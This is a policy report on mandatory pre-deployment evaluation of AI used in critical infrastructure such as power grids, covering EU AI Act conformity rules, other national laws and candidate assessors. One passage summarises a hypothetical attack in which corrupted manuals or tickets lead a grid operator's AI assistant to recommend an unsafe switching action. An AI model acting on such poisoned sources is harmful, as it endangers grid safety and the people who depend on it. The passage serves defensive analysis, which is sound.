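# Mandatory Evaluation of AI Before Use in Critical Infrastructure

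## What is evaluated, and why infrastructure is a special case

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or essential services, such as electricity, water, gas, heating, transport and communications. Lists of these systems differ slightly. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes security risks in these sectors, also counts healthcare and finance. Critical infrastructure runs on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the controller on a waterworks pump. The term excludes office computing, such as the computer that prints the water bills. NIST, the US standards agency, gives industrial control systems and transportation systems as examples of operational technology, and says that all critical infrastructures contain some.

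Infrastructure operators have begun to add AI to their systems. Pre-deployment evaluation means examining an AI system against stated criteria before it enters service. Under a mandatory regime, operators could not legally use the system until it passed. The requirements a regulator could sensibly set depend on what the AI does and what happens when it goes wrong.

### From forecasts to direct control

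Uses of AI in infrastructure differ most in how much stands between the AI's output and a piece of equipment. Load forecasting, which predicts how much electricity customers will draw, is far removed from the equipment. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90% of the Texas load, describes two forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will take. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven learned models, and an eighth, of a different type, adds a forecast for some extreme weather. A bad forecast can leave the grid short of reserves, but staff usually have hours to notice. Utilities hesitate even for uses like this, and Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising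 power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. The article cites an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why.

A disturbance can set off many alarms at once in a control room, and alarm triage means sorting them so that operators see the important ones first. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electricity industry, has demonstrated aLLarMa, which lets an operator ask about alarms in plain English and get an explanation from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The 2026 version adds basic suggested actions. Anyone can try the demonstration online, and it operates no equipment, though a suggestion can still determine what a busy operator does next. ERCOT lists a bolder potential use, in which language models would recommend emergency measures such as load shedding, the deliberate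 disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid.

Anomaly detection software looks for readings that depart from the normal pattern and raises the alarm itself. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, describes models that search supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble. ERCOT is developing a detector for errors in market prices, some of which could go undetected by its current rule-based checks for more than six months.

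In direct control, an AI system acts on equipment without a person in between. According to CISA, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing or keeping a process in a known safe state. A report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions a project on real-time emergency control of the grid by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Published examples are rarer closer to the equipment. Forecasting is in daily use, while the examples of control by learned models are small local functions or research. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. ERCOT's idea of load-shedding advice would be consistent with that guidance only if the operator has time to refuse the advice.

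### What failure looks like

When office software fails, somebody restarts it or restores a backup. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) contrasts office systems, where the main risk is a delay to business and a reboot is acceptable, with operational technology, where human safety comes first and a reboot or even a moment's downtime may be unacceptable. The harms it lists include damaged equipment, releases of hazardous material, and injury or death among employees and people living nearby.

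Infrastructure failures can also spread quickly. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire national loads, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts, in a cascade of about 90 seconds, according to a summary of the official investigation in the trade publication Digital Substation. Voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage, and each disconnection helped push the voltage higher. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. The investigators traced the blackout to voltage management, so it is evidence about grids rather than AI, but any AI that acts on a grid is acting on a system that can fail in this way.

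ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission grid operators, called the blackout a "first of its kind event". A controller tested in March 2025 against every blackout in the European record would not have been tested on one of this type. Data are scarcest for the conditions in which infrastructure most needs to work, and the data on ordinary days are not always good either. ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

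Infrastructure also tends to run on older equipment. NIST puts the usual lifetime of operational technology at 10 to 15 years, with some systems passing 20, compared with three to five years for office components. Old devices may lack the computing power and standard data formats that an AI system relies on, and CISA adds that the AI may not meet the strict timing that control requires. Updates are slow because both the vendor and the operator have to test a change thoroughly, the operator may have to validate the system again, and any outage needs days or weeks of planning. An AI supplier used to releasing a new version every few months will find this awkward, and a regulator will want to know which version the evaluators examined.

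In its comparison, NIST states that high availability "requires exhaustive pre-deployment testing". Engineers accepted that principle long before AI arrived, but nobody can test every combination of inputs that a neural network might receive from a live grid.

### A controller that disconnects customers

A hypothetical example is an AI controller that disconnects some customers to stop a power grid from collapsing. When a grid suddenly loses a large power station, supply falls short of demand and the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops far enough, more generators disconnect to protect themselves and the shortage grows. Cutting off some customers within seconds can restore the balance for everyone else. Conventional relays do this at fixed frequency thresholds. The AI controller uses measurements from across the grid to choose which districts to disconnect and when. It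 is meant to cut off fewer people or prevent collapses that fixed thresholds would not.

The grid needs this controller less than once a year. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and the controller may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Doing nothing, acting too late and disconnecting too little all count as failures. Blacking out a district when the grid doesn't need the controller to act does not count toward this limit, so the controller's specification (the precise statement of what it must and must not do) needs a separate limit for false alarms. The EU AI Act defines a "safety component" as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, and the controller appears to qualify on both grounds.

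CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. That advice is close to useless for this controller. In the Iberian blackout, frequency was falling by 12:33:19, and by 12:33:21 every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Nobody can read, judge and approve a recommendation in two seconds. People have to exercise their judgement earlier, when they decide whether to install the controller, so the evidence available at that point matters far more.

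### Testing a model and testing a system

Much of the public discussion of AI evaluation concerns general-purpose models. An evaluator tests the model on its own by giving it questions or tasks and scoring the answers. System-level evaluation covers the AI together with its equipment, operators and safeguards in one intended use.

Suppose a developer builds the controller around a general-purpose model with excellent scores on power-engineering problems. In service, measurements reach it half a second late, so the districts it chooses to disconnect are correct only for the grid's earlier state. One of those districts has so many rooftop solar panels that it supplies power to the grid at midday, and disconnecting it deepens the shortage. An old circuit breaker opens more slowly than the design documents state. Each of these problems can turn a correct answer into a failed demand, and no test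 of the model could have revealed them, because they are facts about this particular grid. CISA says more generally that putting AI into an existing network "inevitably generates new failure states" for the infrastructure as a whole.

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator installs a vendor's AI assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of those sources. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a human operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Neighbouring parts of the grid come under stress, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and delay the diagnosis. An out-of-date manual could start much the same chain of events without an attacker. Throughout, the model may be working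 as well as it did when it passed its tests. Thapa and colleagues therefore treat trustworthiness as a property of the whole workflow, which has to stay within bounds and remain observable, auditable and recoverable even when data are missing or an emergency leaves little time.

A mediocre model can also be part of an acceptable system if its authority is narrow enough. For example, a runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches the controller, can override it when it is about to exceed safe limits. Model-level tests are still useful. They are comparatively cheap, one set of results can inform decisions about many installations, and a model that cannot do the task on clean data is unlikely to do it on late and noisy data.

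### Verification and its neighbours

Engineers and regulators describe this work with a handful of words that overlap in ordinary speech.

| Term | Meaning | Question for the load-disconnecting controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Examination against stated criteria; the broadest term | Does it meet the limit of one failure in 10,000 demands? |
| Verification | A check of the system against its specification | Does it disconnect the load that the specification prescribes, in the time allowed? |
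| Validation | A check that the system does what its users need in its real setting | Does disconnecting that load save the grid? |
| Audit | Examination of records and practices against rules, usually by an outsider | Did the developer run the tests it reported, on the version that the operator installed? |
| Assurance | Justified confidence that a system is acceptable, and the work of building that confidence | Does all the evidence together justify switching it on? |

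The Iberian blackout shows why engineers distinguish verification from validation. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that load shedding on the transmission grid activated correctly, though the operator lacked the information to judge what happened on the distribution networks. The blackout still happened. Load shedding corrects a shortage of power, but the problem that day was excess voltage, which disconnecting load tends to make worse. By Red Eléctrica's account, the transmission equipment met its specification, but the specified response was wrong for the event. An AI controller trained and tested against the same specification could pass every check and still respond wrongly to such an event.

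"Verification" also has a second sense, which is likely to cause misunderstanding. Policy writers often mean an independent check that a developer's claims are true, much as arms inspectors verify a declaration. EPRI's slides on aLLarMa, for instance, state that guardrails built into the design "eliminate hallucinations", meaning the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. An engineer verifying the tool would ask for a specification of permitted answers and check the software against it, and could do so as an EPRI employee. In the policy sense, somebody outside EPRI would have to test the claim. The outsider could also check a claim unrelated to any specification, such as how many hours of testing took place. A statute that requires a controller to be "verified" without defining the term could oblige a developer either to check the controller against a specification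 or to have its claims checked independently.

### Evidence for the controller

A developer seeking approval for the controller could begin with test results. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the system gives the right output. Its value depends on how closely the test cases resemble the conditions in service, and engineers call a difference between the two distribution shift. The developer could also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated range, or connect the controller to a simulated grid and hire people to search for disturbances that make it fail. These results all hold within an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the regulator approves the system to work, so the developer has to state the limits of that range.

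CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production with real hardware in the loop, and only then in production. In production, testers can confirm that the controller receives its measurements and stays inactive on ordinary days, but not that it would save a grid. Nobody will push a live grid to the edge of collapse for a test, and at less than one demand a year, recording 10,000 demands in service would take more than 10,000 years. The developer might therefore add a runtime monitor and also offer evidence about that simpler component. To connect all this evidence, the developer would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the controller is acceptably safe for this use on this grid.

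## What the law requires before AI enters service

In the European Union, the developer of the load-disconnecting controller will soon have to gather some of this evidence by law. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the fullest existing mandate for evaluating AI before use. It is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member state without further national legislation. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, and most of those fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. If a vendor builds the controller and a grid operator installs it, the vendor is the provider and the grid operator is the deployer. A grid operator that builds its own controller is both.

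The high-risk duties do not apply yet. For critical infrastructure they start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than legislators first planned.

### Which infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers AI that its provider intends as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation are not on this list, and separate EU legislation covers AI in their equipment.

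Nearly everything therefore depends on the definition of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended that definition in July 2026. A component still qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous, but a safety function now means that the component's intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A new paragraph excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of matters such as efficiency, convenience or quality control. The next paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider can't avoid the definition by describing a dangerous system as an efficiency tool.

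The controller still qualifies on both grounds. Its purpose is to prevent a collapse in which hospitals lose mains power and traffic lights go out, and its failure would let that collapse happen.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that fall within a listed use but pose no significant risk, for example because they carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects the exemption to be of little use in this field, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than the minor tasks legislators meant to exempt.

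### The Commission's narrower reading

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would narrow the category in two ways.

The AI must have a direct protective function, which the Commission reads as protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure itself against events that would injure people or damage property. AI that detects dangerous conditions, finds worn parts, blocks an unsafe start or triggers a safe stop can qualify. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not qualify, and neither do systems used solely for cybersecurity, even though a cyberattack can stop a plant.

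The deployer must also be a "critical entity", an organisation designated by a member state under a separate EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but unregulated at a small distribution company without the designation. The provider may not know whether a customer is designated, because the European Commission does not expect critical entities to reveal their status to suppliers. The Commission suggests that critical entities write the high-risk requirements into their purchasing contracts instead, or that providers build to those requirements for all customers.

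The draft contains examples on each side of the line:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a likely outage |
| Water | Sensing pressure in a monitoring system; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
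| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that detect problems but cannot intervene |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic; spotting heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

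In the clearest examples, the classification depends on how directly the AI acts on the equipment. AI that changes traffic lights is high-risk, while demand forecasting is not. Anomaly detection on a power grid can be classified either way. It is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator to check and so "enriches" the operator's decisions. It's hard to see how a control room would distinguish these two uses.

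The outage-warning example has a similar problem. The Commission excludes the tool partly because it does not act by itself and the operator decides what to do, but earlier in the same draft the Commission writes that human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III. The Commission also gives a better reason, which is that the warning is one precaution among several and the grid can operate safely without it. That is a factual claim about a particular control room, though, and it can stop being true as operators come to rely on the tool.

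One of the Commission's examples may no longer hold after the July amendment. The Commission places an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals outside the category because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and cause problems with the electricity supply. Under the amended Act, a system qualifies if its failure "would endanger health and safety", and that paragraph does not contain the word "direct". The Commission wrote its draft before the amendment became law, so the final version will have to address the difference.

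A provider could draw two arguments from the draft for keeping the load-disconnecting controller out of the category. One is that the controller prevents a loss of service, while the generators' own protection keeps the equipment physically intact. This argument is weak because the amended definition covers risks to people's health and safety and does not mention the physical integrity of infrastructure. The Commission also treats some AI that only supports shutdown decisions as high-risk.

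The provider has a better argument if the grid operator keeps its conventional relays in place behind the AI controller. The European Commission asks evaluators to consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm, so the provider could argue that the relays are the real safety component. A working backup does reduce the risk, but the relays only help if they act in time after the AI has disconnected the wrong districts, and somebody has to show that they do. If the backup takes the controller out of the category, the Act no longer requires anyone to show this.

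The guidelines will not be binding even when final. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities will probably follow the Commission. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company.

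### What the provider must show

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 9, the provider must manage risk throughout the system's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures to reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before selling it or putting it into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance to suit the system's purpose.

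The limit of one failure in 10,000 demands is a threshold of this kind. The Act sets no figure, so it has to come from the provider, its customer or the rules of the grid. A provider that chose one failure in 100 would have to justify that as appropriate for a device that prevents blackouts. It probably couldn't, but under the procedure for infrastructure, nobody outside the company would have to examine the justification before the controller went live.

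Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical and functional setting in which the system will work. Most of the controller's data will come from simulation because real collapses are so rare, so the provider will have to argue that simulated collapses represent real ones. Few providers of emergency systems could comply without the qualifier "as far as possible".

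Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market. It covers the design, data, test methods and results, and includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Small companies may use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. This would partly address the problem Wilden's expert described, in which utilities cannot reconstruct what an AI system did. For a controller that acts within two seconds, the log may be the only account of what happened. Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that cover what the system can do, how accurate it is and which circumstances could make it fail.

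Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, and intervene or stop it. The controller could not meet these requirements during a collapse if they were read literally. But the Act ties the oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider could reasonably comply by letting operators switch the controller off in advance, limit which districts it may disconnect, and restore the load afterwards. The provider would need to document why operators cannot intervene during a collapse.

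Under Article 15, a system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, according to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 15*. The provider declares the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as the late measurements that could mislead the controller. The cybersecurity measures must address attacks specific to AI, including corrupted training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. Under the July amendment, a system that already meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

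The word "appropriate" is vague. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity rules and notes that earlier legal work paid little attention to them. Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both exam-marking software and grid controllers. The legislators expected technical standards to supply the detail, but those standards are late.

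The Act also lets the provider choose its evidence. It requires tests, but not a formal proof, a simulated grid, a search for disturbances that make the controller fail, or a safety case. A conscientious provider would use such methods to support its documentation.

It could also run a trial in real conditions before launch. Article 60 permits this for the uses in Annex III if the national authority approves the test plan. The trial can last six months and be extended once for six more, so even the longest trial of the controller could easily end without a real demand.

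### The provider assesses itself

The procedure for proving compliance is called conformity assessment. For some products, a notified body, an outside organisation designated by an EU state, carries out the assessment or takes part in it. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to follow a procedure "based on internal control", without a notified body.

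Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which covers areas including design control, testing and record-keeping. The provider also examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI meets Articles 9 to 15. It then checks that its design process and post-sale monitoring plan match the documentation.

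If the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system. Most high-risk systems under Annex III go into an EU database, much of which is open to the public, but Article 49 requires critical infrastructure systems to be registered at national level instead. Attackers could use a public list to learn which utilities rely on which AI, but without one, outside researchers can't easily find out what is in service.

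No authority has to read the provider's documentation before launch, though national authorities can demand it later. A provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. These fines give providers a reason to assess themselves honestly. With ordinary products, early complaints also help authorities decide what to investigate. But a controller that sits idle for a year produces no complaints, so a careless assessment might not be discovered until there is a blackout.

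The Act also leaves a gap on the operator's side. Article 27 requires many public bodies and providers of public services to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but it exempts critical infrastructure. The grid operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the controller and monitor it in use, but doesn't have to make its own assessment before switching the controller on. Yet the operator is far more likely than the vendor to know about a slow circuit breaker or a district full of solar panels. A vendor that takes seriously its duty to consider the setting will ask about such conditions, but the law would be stronger if it also required the operator to disclose them.

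AI in products that already need third-party assessment goes through a different procedure. Section A of Annex I lists EU product laws covering lifts, pressure equipment, cableways and medical devices, among others. If AI is a safety component of a product covered by these laws, and that product needs third-party assessment, the AI is also high-risk. The product's existing assessment then also covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

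A district heating plant might have two AI systems. One operates a safety valve on a pressure vessel, and a notified body would normally examine that system as part of the pressure equipment. The other shuts down pumps across the city's network when it detects a burst main. An error in the second system could affect far more people, but if that system is high-risk under Annex III alone, its provider assesses it without a notified body.

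The difference is greatest where standards are missing. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, technical standards the EU has officially recognised. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or similar official specifications that cover all the requirements for high-risk AI. Where none exist, the manufacturer needs the notified body, but the provider of an infrastructure system still assesses itself.

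Products covered by the laws in Section B, which include those on rail and civil aviation, follow a different route from those in Section A. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly, and legislators will add equivalent requirements to each sector's own rules. The July amendments moved machinery into Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

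The Act's drafters said they relied on self-assessment because certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the other uses in Annex III. They therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to critical infrastructure later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether the bodies have enough capacity. In July, the European Union introduced a list of codes that defines what notified bodies may assess. It has codes for AI in regulated products and for biometric systems, but so far none for critical infrastructure.

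Supervision stays national as well. The amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, but they exclude critical infrastructure. A national authority would still supervise the controller if an AI company built it on its own language model.

### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

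The European Union's main reasons, given in the regulation's preamble, are delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Standards matter because a system that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The provider of the controller could then point to an agreed test method instead of defending its own interpretation of "appropriate".

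The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the delay in producing harmonised standards. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, so providers did not yet have an official standard for testing whether a controller is robust.

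The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are not ready. That may be uncomfortable for providers, but if the date had depended on the standards, companies on the drafting committees would have had a reason to work slowly.

The transitional rules also give providers an incentive to release systems early. Systems on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble, the exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units after the deadline without additional certification.

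The exemption for older systems matters more for infrastructure than for most software because infrastructure equipment stays in use for so long. The operator of a privately owned grid could run an exempt controller into the 2040s. Some exemption is reasonable, since applying the rules to every existing system at once might force operators to remove equipment that works well. Exempting new units of an old model is harder to justify because nobody has installed them yet.

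### The United States: voluntary guidance and a state law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. General reliability and safety rules still apply to grid operators and other utilities, but the main federal documents on AI in infrastructure are voluntary.

The most specific guidance is the document on operational technology that CISA and its partner agencies jointly published in December 2025. Its advice to infrastructure operators on testing in stages is more concrete than anything in Articles 9 to 15. Operators can ignore the advice without breaking the law, but they might have to explain that decision to a court or an insurer after an accident. They can also make the guidance binding on a vendor by writing it into a contract.

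NIST published a concept note in April 2026 for a critical-infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a general method for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI, and a profile adapts it to a particular sector or use. The framework is voluntary and the concept note is only an early outline of planned work, so neither requires a provider or operator to show anything about an AI system before it is used. A finished profile could still influence practice, because legislators and purchasers sometimes refer to NIST's documents in binding rules and contracts.

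Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects the private use of computing from state restrictions, but it also covers AI in critical infrastructure. A deployer whose facility is controlled wholly or partly by a critical AI system must develop a reasonable risk management policy. The deployer must consider a recognised framework when writing the policy, such as NIST's or an international standard for managing AI. A plan that the deployer prepared under federal requirements is also sufficient.

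This duty is binding, and it falls on the operator, whom the European rules largely exempt from assessment. But the statute requires the policy "after deploying the system", so an operator in Montana could switch on the load-disconnecting controller first and write its policy later. The law also does not require test results, so even an operator who promptly wrote a thorough policy would not have to show that the controller works. It regulates how AI is managed in service and is therefore not an example of mandatory pre-deployment evaluation.

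### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the European duties for infrastructure. It binds companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport.

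A company must review in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion. European providers get less help, because they have to interpret the examples in the EU's draft guidelines by themselves. If the system is high-impact, the company must prepare a risk management plan, set up measures to explain the system's results and protect users, arrange human supervision, and keep documents showing that it has done these things.

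The Korean law is less strict about evaluation itself. Before offering a system, a company has to "endeavour" to assess its impact on people's basic rights and to obtain certification. A regulator would struggle to penalise a company that tried and failed, or that claimed to have tried. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The controller's developer would need a documented plan in South Korea, but would not have to prove a failure rate or submit to an outside test.

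Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in effect since March 2026, is closer to the European model and goes further in one respect. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before use, and again after significant changes. The prime minister issues a list of high-risk systems and decides which need a certificate from an outside assessment body. For the rest, the provider may assess its own system or hire such a body.

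Under this arrangement, the Vietnamese government can require independent certification for a grid controller by adding it to the list. The European Commission has a comparable power under Article 43, but so far it has left infrastructure providers to assess their own systems. The protection the Vietnamese rule offers will depend on which systems the government lists and whether the country has assessors competent to examine them.

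## Who would carry out the evaluation

In the EU, the company that builds the load-disconnecting controller will also assess it. A government that wanted an outside assessment would struggle to find an organisation that understands both power grids and learned models and can obtain evidence the developer would rather keep to itself.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | What it knows | What it can see | Who pays | Can it refuse permission? | What it lacks |
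| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer or operator | The developer knows the design and training data; the operator knows the grid | Everything on its own side | Itself | It can decide not to launch | Independence |
| Accredited private assessor | Test methods and product law | What its client submits | Usually the client | It can refuse a certificate, which blocks the launch only if the law requires one | Experience with AI in infrastructure |
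| Sector regulator | How plants fail | Whatever its legal powers reach | Taxpayers or the industry, through fees | Yes, where the law requires a licence | AI specialists |
| National AI testing institute | General-purpose models | What AI companies agree to share | Taxpayers | Usually not | Knowledge of plants |
| Public laboratory | Simulation and physical equipment | What the developer or sponsor supplies | Government and research sponsors | No | Legal powers |

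A serious argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows what went into the controller and the operator knows about the slow circuit breaker, while an outsider might need months to learn either. The operator also has a lot to lose from a blackout. But a developer that has spent years on a product has little desire to find a fault that would delay its sale, and readers of its report can't tell how hard it looked. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select.

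For infrastructure, the obvious alternative is the sector regulator. A nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut, and an aviation authority can keep a new aircraft type on the ground, until the applicant has answered its questions. Some regulators also have long experience with evidence from simulation, which the controller's developer will depend on. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing guidance on computer models that predict how a reactor behaves in an accident. Applicants have to show that such a model is valid, for example by comparing its predictions with experiments. An assessor of the controller would also have to ask whether the simulated grid is valid.

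Energy regulators are generally in a weaker position than nuclear regulators. They tend to set prices and enforce reliability rules, and they don't license every control device that a grid operator installs. A German plan would concentrate the supervision of AI products at the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates the country's electricity and gas networks. People who understand load shedding would then work in the same agency as people who enforce the AI Act, although the Act gives them no right to approve a controller before launch. In *KI-MIG* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection companies, welcomed the plan and called for the agency to build up its supervision quickly.

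Regulators who are short of specialists are tempted to hand part of the checking back to the manufacturer, as the US aviation authority did with Boeing. Public laboratories could fill some of that gap, since they own simulators and test equipment that few regulators could justify buying. But laboratories also develop controllers themselves. PNNL, for example, has described a research project on emergency grid control by reinforcement learning, and a laboratory that helped develop a method is a poor judge of products that use it. Air pollution research offers a partial remedy. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Health Effects Institute takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, but committees independent of these sponsors evaluate its projects.

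### Who checks the checkers

An assessor's certificate is worth little unless somebody has examined the assessor. In the EU, a company that wants to become a notified body for AI normally goes through these steps:

1. **Accreditation.** The company applies to a national accreditation body, such as the Dutch Accreditation Council. That body examines the company's staff, methods and impartiality against international standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for organisations that certify products.
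2. **Designation.** The company applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks it against Article 31 of the AI Act. The company must be independent of the providers it assesses, must not have helped to design their systems, and must employ enough people who understand the relevant kinds of AI. The European Union's *Recital 126* (2024) adds suitable cybersecurity, because assessors hold other firms' secrets. An accreditation certificate is the usual proof, but the authority can accept other documents.
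3. **Notification.** The authority informs the Commission and the other member states. Under the European Union's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024), it must state which assessment activities and which types of AI the designation covers. The others have two weeks to object, or two months if there is no accreditation certificate.
4. **Listing.** The Commission gives the body an identification number and adds it to a public list, as the European Commission's *Article 35* explains.
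5. **Supervision.** The body reports its decisions to the authority, including every certificate that it refuses, suspends or withdraws, under the European Union's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024). The authority can restrict or withdraw the designation.

The chain of checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which review one another. Their European association runs these peer reviews, in which teams from other countries visit each body and check its work against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

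Kalkar and colleagues point out that competence with a method doesn't make the method valid. A laboratory could run a simulated blackout faultlessly and still learn very little if the simulated grid behaves unlike the real one. Not every AI standard concerns the product, either. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify a company's AI management system. Such a certificate describes how well the developer organises its work, not whether the controller would protect a grid.

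Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a tougher test of evaluators from forensic science. An outside organisation slips simulated cases into a laboratory's routine work, and the staff don't know which cases are real. A regulator could similarly send an assessor a controller with a planted fault, such as a tendency to act on stale measurements, and see whether the assessor finds it.

Member states have probably designated few notified bodies under the AI Act, though the exact number is unclear. A country needs a notifying authority before it can designate any. The deadline for designating both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority was August 2025. In June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act, counted nine member states that had designated both, twelve that had partly done so, and six that had designated neither.

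In *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI*, the German testing company DEKRA describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act. Its accreditation, from the Dutch Accreditation Council, covers biometric systems, which identify or classify people by physical traits. Accreditation alone does not make DEKRA a notified body for AI.

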